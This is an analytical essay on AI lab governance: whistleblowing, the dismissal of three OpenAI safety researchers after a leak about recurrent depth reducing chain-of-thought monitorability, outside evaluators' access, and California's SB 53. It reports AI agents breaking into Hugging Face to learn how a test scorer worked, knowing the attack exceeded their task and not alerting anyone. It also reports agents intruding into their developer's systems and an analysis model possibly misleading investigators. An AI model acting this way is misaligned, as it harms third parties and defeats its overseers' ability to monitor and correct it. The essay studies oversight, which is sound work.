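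A channel for reporting broken rules suits an employee who knows the company skipped a required test. It would have done little for Coxon, who knew of no broken rule but thought the whole enterprise was reckless. Aschenbrenner had no trouble getting his memo to board members, but by his account the company punished him for it. The open letter's signatories asked for an anonymous route to an independent expert body as well as to the company, and neither hotline provides this. Such a body could tell an employee whether a worrying result was already known and under control, which might prevent some mistaken leaks.

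Whether staff know about these channels and trust them matters more than what companies promise in their policies. An anonymous survey could measure this, but only if most employees answered it. If 30% respond and 80% of them say they trust the hotline, the share of all employees who trust it could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on what the others think. The people who trust the company least may also be the least willing to believe that its survey is anonymous. It would therefore be better for an outside body to run the survey, and it should publish the response rate with the result.

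### Whether companies fear losing staff

Wiblin argues that employee pressure has worked remarkably well given how little effort has gone into it, partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing. He also thinks companies fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

AI companies pay as if they feared losing employees. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about six times Google's average before its stock market listing, adjusted for inflation. In an article on the competition for talent, Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI also ended a restriction on when new employees' shares could vest. But large awards make it expensive to resign. If a researcher who expects another $1.5 million next year objects to a decision, her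 managers may correctly guess that she will stay anyway.

The best evidence of what staff can do together comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back, and it did so within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. This supports Wiblin's view that companies can't ignore their staff, but the employees used their power to defeat the board that was supposed to supervise the company.

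The exit agreements also fit his argument, since OpenAI retreated the day after staff questioned its executives. But this was a favourable case because the clause threatened every employee's money, the company lost little by removing it, and the press and possible lawsuits also put pressure on it.

Staff have had less success when they wanted OpenAI to spend more on safety or move more slowly. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on the long-term risks of AI, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved some of its members elsewhere. If it had mainly feared losing such people, it might have strengthened the team to keep the rest. Its dismissal of three more safety researchers in October 2026 also suggests that it doesn't think every researcher is worth keeping.

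Staff pressure therefore seems to work best when many employees share a complaint, can easily find other jobs, and want something the company can grant fairly easily. A delay to a major model is hard to grant, and many employees will demand one only if concern is widespread. Competition for talent may still help more slowly, by rewarding companies with a good reputation for safety. Coxon, Leike and Markov all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But each time a worried researcher leaves, the company loses someone who would have objected to its next decision, and may find it easier to hire a replacement who won't.

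## The Astra leak and the three dismissed OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating a leak about the design of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The leaked detail was a trade secret that rivals could profit from, but it also mattered for safety because it affected how well people could follow what Astra was doing. Staff who wanted to discuss the danger with outsiders had to avoid revealing the design, and OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the researchers did.

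### Recurrent depth

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* appeared on 1 September, two days before OpenAI launched Astra. It reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an unnamed source with knowledge of Astra's development said that OpenAI was using "recurrent depth".

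A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each doing a calculation on the previous layer's result, and then writes one token. The number of calculations in a row is the model's depth, which limits how much it can work out before writing that token. On a hard problem, the model therefore writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and uses them as input for the next ones. Developers can also read the chain of thought, which isn't a complete record of what happens inside the model but has helped OpenAI catch misbehaviour during training.

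A model with recurrent depth sends its intermediate result through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. In *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, Olson compares this to a factory that replaces a long line of workstations with a few that work on the product repeatedly. The model gets more computation out of the same parameters, so a smaller and cheaper model can do harder work.

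Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem needs 6,000 calculations in a row. If every calculation is useful, the model has to write 100 tokens along the way. If it runs 20 of its layers three times, it does 100 calculations per token and needs only 60 tokens. If it runs those layers ten times, it does 240 calculations per token and needs 25. The model is no larger, but people have a quarter as much to read. Real models are less tidy, and developers have to train a model to use the extra loops, but the trade-off is the same.

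Safety researchers were already worried about this in July 2025, when 41 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They asked developers to measure how well people could monitor their models and to report the results in system cards. They also asked developers to "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT [chain of thought] monitorability" (quoted in Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*). The co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led the paper before they joined the company.

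### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several other experts feared the precedent more than the model, because they expected other companies to copy OpenAI and go further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that investigators had reconstructed the Hugging Face attack largely by reading the agents' chains of thought.

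Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 couldn't work out much before writing something down, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write out much of its reasoning. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible.

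This was a fairly good answer for a company with a secret to protect, because it put a limit on the danger without explaining the method. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number or check it. Depth is also only part of what matters, since a better-trained model may do more with the same number of calculations. OpenAI's system card, published days later, reported reduced monitorability, as Gizmodo noted.

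### What outsiders would have known without the leak

Even without the leak, outsiders would therefore have learned almost as soon that Astra was harder to monitor. Testing this properly takes longer than two days, so OpenAI had almost certainly found the problem before the leak and probably planned to report it. The company's blog post on 1 September was much less informative. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI promised in the post to deploy Astra "with additional chain-of-thought monitoring", which most readers would have taken as good news.

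Without the leak, however, outsiders might not have heard about recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" using the technique and cited The Information, which suggests that the leak remained the main public source three months later. The public also can't tell how much OpenAI had told European regulators in confidence under their filing rules.

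It isn't clear how much of the drop in monitorability is due to recurrent depth. draganover collects evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning, so some of the drop might have happened with an ordinary architecture. Pachocki similarly said that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Korbak worked at OpenAI on finding the root cause, but he hasn't said publicly what it was.

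A customer deciding whether to use Astra mostly needed the test results, which OpenAI supplied with the model. Someone trying to prevent an industry-wide shift to unreadable models also needed to know the design, because the test results cover only Astra and the design suggests how easily the next model could be harder to read. In the example above, the developer makes the model much harder to read by raising the number of loops from three to ten, without making it any bigger. Governments and other companies would want to know about that before the next model exists, which is the best public-interest argument for the leak.

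OpenAI could have met much of this need without describing the design, by publishing the longest task each model can do without writing out any reasoning and promising to warn people before exceeding some limit. By December, according to draganover, it had done part of this by publishing how its models' ability to work without written reasoning rises as they get better at predicting text.

The leak may also have increased the danger. Academics had studied this kind of hidden reasoning for years, so the valuable secret was probably that OpenAI had made it work in a frontier model. Such news encourages rivals to try it too. Pachocki said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures", and the three dismissed researchers later wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. No one has shown that a rival changed its plans because of the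 leak. The leak did prompt Pachocki to publicly state a limit on Astra's depth, which he might not otherwise have done.

### The investigation and the dismissals

The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article from late October, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Within weeks of the leak, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was looking for the source. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

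Both Balesni and Korbak had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Over the summer Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building models with unreadable reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included Pachocki, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

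Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

In September OpenAI's security staff called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October.

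A week later, on 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and said they didn't know who was. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and not to go ahead with anything that made its models even harder to monitor. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

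OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. They said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

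Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published a reply, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

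### Where the two accounts conflict

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leaked Astra's design? | It suspected the three of passing design details to Greenblatt | They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company | The source is unknown; Greenblatt denies being it |
| Did the three break the rules? | They broke "clear policies" | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time, while policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still changing | OpenAI has not published its evidence |
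| Did using Signal matter? | It was not an approved channel, but was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Both sides say it counted against them |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss Wang? | It had no problem with her access to an executive's email | OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed the email | She had the access; what OpenAI objected to is unclear |
| Did their safety views matter? | No | Balesni believes they were the reason | The motive is unknown |

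The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

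None of these reasons is the leak to The Information, and OpenAI doesn't accuse the three of it in its statement either. The public can't tell whether the leak investigation legitimately uncovered other misconduct or whether OpenAI failed to find the leaker and punished conduct it had previously tolerated. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

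Casar and his colleagues called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group, but nobody has established this. The researchers' account is that what they shared outside the company was authorised and part of their work, whereas if OpenAI is right, some of it was a leak and possibly whistleblowing as well. Balesni's warnings to a board member come closer to whistleblowing, since he was reporting a danger internally, but OpenAI has never said it objected to them.

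Most of the people commenting have a stake. The researchers want to protect their reputations, and OpenAI wants to keep the trust of its staff, investors and regulators. Greenblatt had campaigned against designs like the reported one before he became a suspect, and METR has since hired him. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) condemns the dismissals, but Karl Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers professionally or as advocates. Casar had been pressing OpenAI for information since August. Their arguments may still be right, but their interests are a reason to give more weight to the few facts that both sides accept.

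### The need to enforce confidentiality

OpenAI can't protect its designs if each employee decides alone what is safe to send to an outsider. Balesni says he removed the secrets from his proposal before sharing it, and he may have done so carefully. But he badly wanted outsiders to support the proposal, and an author can easily miss a revealing detail in his own document. A company could reasonably require a second person to check such a document before it is sent.

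The disappearing messages are a similar problem. They protect an employee whose phone is stolen, so Korbak has a point about security. But they also delete the evidence of what he sent, some of which could have cleared him. An approved, encrypted channel that kept a record would probably have served both him and OpenAI better.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic treats architecture as especially sensitive. When it announced "employee-like access" for METR's staff in October, it told its own employees not to share model architectures with METR's staff because of the high risk of leaks. Outside evaluators also depend on confidentiality, because a company will show them less if it expects anything they see to reach a journalist.

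OpenAI's refusal to publish its evidence also proves little, because the evidence might contain the secret it wants to protect or private information about the three researchers. The company also doesn't always put secrecy before safety. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, disclosed internal measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Even so, he and OpenAI chose what to publish and when.

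Koch finds it telling that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. The contrast is less damning than it sounds, since a company can give evaluators access without letting every employee decide how much. It is more troubling in Korbak's case, because OpenAI had appointed him to deal with METR. If he used the wrong channel, OpenAI still needs to explain why it didn't just tell him to use another one. OpenAI said in its statement that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it presumably believes he did something worse.

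### How the dismissals can deter other staff

Employees who hear about the dismissals know that three people known for defending monitorability lost their jobs, and that at least two of them had worked closely with outside safety researchers, but they can't see OpenAI's evidence. They may also remember that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he shared a document with outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good reasons each time, employees have to estimate their own risk from what is public.

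Suppose she notices a worrying result and is 95% sure the rules let her discuss it with an outside evaluator. If she is wrong, she could lose her job and $1.5 million in stock awards, roughly OpenAI's average per employee in 2025. Her expected loss in stock alone is $75,000, while almost all the benefit of the conversation goes to other people. If clear rules cut the chance of a mistake to one in a thousand, that loss falls to $1,500. Clearer rules would therefore help a great deal, even if OpenAI punished breaches just as severely.

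The evidence so far that staff have become more cautious is weak. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter and is reporting what others told him, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm his account publicly. OpenAI says that "spirited and highly critical" debates about safety happen every day. Both accounts could be true, because staff may argue freely with one another and still avoid outsiders.

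According to the Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to Casar in August didn't mention these warnings. If employees are too nervous to talk, an outside evaluator or a member of Congress who doesn't know what to ask may never hear about the next warning.

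In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which partly addressed the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon outside assessment. All three researchers objected that the terms gave far less access than Altman had promised. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the dismissals may have made staff more reluctant to speak to the assessors. That reluctance, like fear of using a company hotline, would be hard for an outsider to detect.

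OpenAI may have acted in good faith and still caused this harm. Balesni himself partly hoped the explanation was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A clumsy investigation would be less blameworthy than deliberate retaliation, but it would hardly reassure employees who might be investigated next.

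OpenAI could reduce the damage without revealing anything about Astra's design. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled, and OpenAI could give them one in confidence. It could also publish the policies it says they broke, with the dates they took effect, so that readers could see whether the rules were as clear as it claims. And it could let an independent lawyer read the full file and state publicly whether each researcher broke a rule that already existed, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for the same thing. If the evidence is as strong as OpenAI says, this review would help the company as much as its staff.

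## Disclosure to outside evaluators under confidentiality

A lawyer who read OpenAI's file on the three researchers could say, without revealing Astra's design, whether they had broken a rule. AI companies sometimes answer questions about their models in the same way, by showing confidential material to a few outside evaluators who then tell the public their conclusions. Readers mostly can't check the evidence, so they need to know the terms on which the evaluators worked.

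### How a review runs

In November 2026, the research lab Transluce agreed to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, and published unusually detailed terms for the review. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI had to approve each person Transluce sent and could screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI then agreed to give Transluce's staff six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

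OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce otherwise controls the text. It may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted version.

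### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much these terms matter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and how they worked. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was a METR contractor.

They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

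OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more and got about 200. They received the full record of the agents' main message board only late on the last day, and told OpenAI that they couldn't yet draw confident conclusions.

On a second two-day visit in early August, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much fuller set and invited the investigators back for two more days. This time they could identify the likely author of 99 of 100 sampled messages.

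If the review had ended on schedule, it would have relied on the first transcripts OpenAI selected, which left out most of the attack. There is no sign that OpenAI chose them to mislead anyone. It had searched for evidence of intrusion, and it helped measure how much they had missed.

### What METR could not see

The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't test the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

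The investigators' questions covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier message boards and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' remit also excluded judging OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes, and asking whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had already recorded the Medicare breach when the last visit began, but METR's report contained nothing about it.

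There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Wijk and colleagues reply that people could not have done the job in the time available without the agents.

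### What OpenAI removed and what METR added

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

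OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stand by their findings, but admit that they made some judgment calls to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. Other evaluators may feel the same pressure, though few are this candid about it.

The report still corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents broke into Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had reported that they did it to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. A company that accepted the first explanation might just guard the answers better, which would do little about agents trying to fool the scorer.

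METR also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. A search found at most six agents that had thought of alerting a human, and none of them did. METR quoted some of the agents' reasoning. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report of the same day for quoting almost none.

That summer, METR and Redwood did a second review at OpenAI, which covered the company's system for monitoring its agents. The publication terms were much tighter. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system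 in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The September pledges

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from this arrangement, but its point about timing is sound, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

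In September Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The phrase comes from a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which notes that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open.

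Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It gave up the right to block publication and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of its three levels, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

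OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work would support its commitments under the accord. thezvi points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Review | Access | Limits on what the evaluator can publish |
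|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Three people, six days, seven questions | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; METR could say whether this mattered |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring | Two people, three weeks | Broad summary only; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, close to employee access | Narrow categories of redaction, which METR can describe and dispute |
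| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months, approved staff contacts | Confidential information; limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models | Non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |

METR's new work at OpenAI begins with misbehaviour in one very large training run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a broader review of monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, none of the four reviews addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

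These agreements had produced little for the public to judge by early December. Transluce's six-week period was only due to start then, and Apollo's four-month period had barely begun. OpenAI and Transluce intend to add about eight weeks with broader access in early 2027.

### The objections

Evaluators depend on the companies they judge for access. OpenAI decided how much data METR saw at Hugging Face. It also controlled how fast METR could work by limiting its use of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it later raised the limit tenfold. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked for the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. No company currently has to grant evaluators that level of access and independence.

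Evaluators reply that they can publish the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Publishing the conditions helps because a company that invites evaluators to gain credibility will gain little if they report being denied the important files. But this works only if readers look at the conditions as well as the conclusion.

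Limited contact with staff is a particular weakness. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to tell Apollo something about her managers would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the wiki incident, also objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages.

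OpenAI says that there are no standards for this kind of work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Before he left, Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, had seen evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were "having these conversations at all", since Altman had already promised the evaluators employee-like access.

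Frontier Model Forum (2025) acknowledged that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards made their methods inconsistent. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it has a blind spot, the public may get the same mistaken reassurance about both companies.

Bringing in commercial firms would add people, but also conflicts of interest. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators that hold its shares or receive its funding. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this sort of commercial tie in an open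 letter. Anthropic concedes that standards for funding aren't settled, and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

The hardest objection to answer is that confidentiality limits what evaluators can publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If METR had worked under that rule in August, it could have told the public very little, because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them, but the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

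Companies do have real secrets to protect, and The Straits Times reports that they worry evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR tries to limit that risk by sorting what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. Still, Anthropic's terms with METR show that a rule narrower than a ban on disclosing any results about a model is workable, at least on paper.

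### Reading approval and silence

A favourable report is evidence only about the questions the evaluator asked. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that the evaluator would find and report such a problem 60% of the time, a clean report should lower her estimate to about 15%. But if half of all such problems lie outside the agreed scope, the chance that the evaluator would report an existing problem falls to 30%, and her estimate should fall only to about 23%. The effect is the same if the evaluator looks everywhere but can't publish half of what it finds.

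METR's investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's own report on the breach before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their presence at OpenAI also wasn't an endorsement of the report.

When an evaluator reports no problem, how much that should reassure readers depends on what the evaluator was free to say. If METR publishes a report on Anthropic and mentions no troubling redactions, readers can take some comfort, because METR could have objected. The same omission from the summary of OpenAI's monitoring system would be much less reassuring. Evaluators can sometimes vouch for redactions after reading the text that was removed. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria.

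An evaluator with a right to object may not always use it. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it was fairly selective about which redactions it contested, and that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note to readers. It also refrained from making some unflattering claims.

For the same project, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without METR announcing it. This probably made it easier to recruit companies. But readers can't tell whether a company missing from the report refused to take part, was never invited, or left because it disliked the draft. As in Dye's theory, the companies with innocent reasons for being absent make the others look less suspicious. An evaluator could largely prevent this by publishing a list of the companies it invited and those that withdrew, without revealing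 anything it had learned about their models.

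## What the law requires companies to disclose and whom it protects

Evaluators can publish a list of the companies that refused them access, but they can't compel access as a legislature can. California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what developers of the most powerful models must disclose, and other laws bar employers from punishing staff who report certain dangers. Most of these rules are so new that their wording is still the best guide to what they will achieve.

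### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including computing power used for later modifications. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

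A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does, how it protects the weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the same information.

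The report is due by the time the company releases the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. Google could no longer release a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card by calling it experimental, at least if the model was above the computing threshold. But each company decides in its own framework when a modified model is different enough to need a new report. SB 53 requires a summary of whatever assessments the framework calls for, but it doesn't name any test that a company must run.

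Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is sensible because readers who know that something is missing can ask about it.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives more information than the public does. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

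Those deadlines are much shorter than the 84 days that passed before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, but they probably wouldn't have applied to it. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer might argue that the Hugging Face attack fits this description, but an agent copying non-public files from a government statistics portal almost certainly doesn't. Even when a deadline applies, the law requires the company to notify the state, not the victim.

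The public will see little of the incident reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that fails to publish the short report required for a new model apparently risks no fine under this law.

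SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it gives companies a reason to promise less or to keep their promises vague.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by any model that became very capable at hacking, and the group claimed that these were missing. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Neither the allegation nor the denial is a legal finding,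 and the Midas Project can't take the matter to court itself.

### The EU's AI Act

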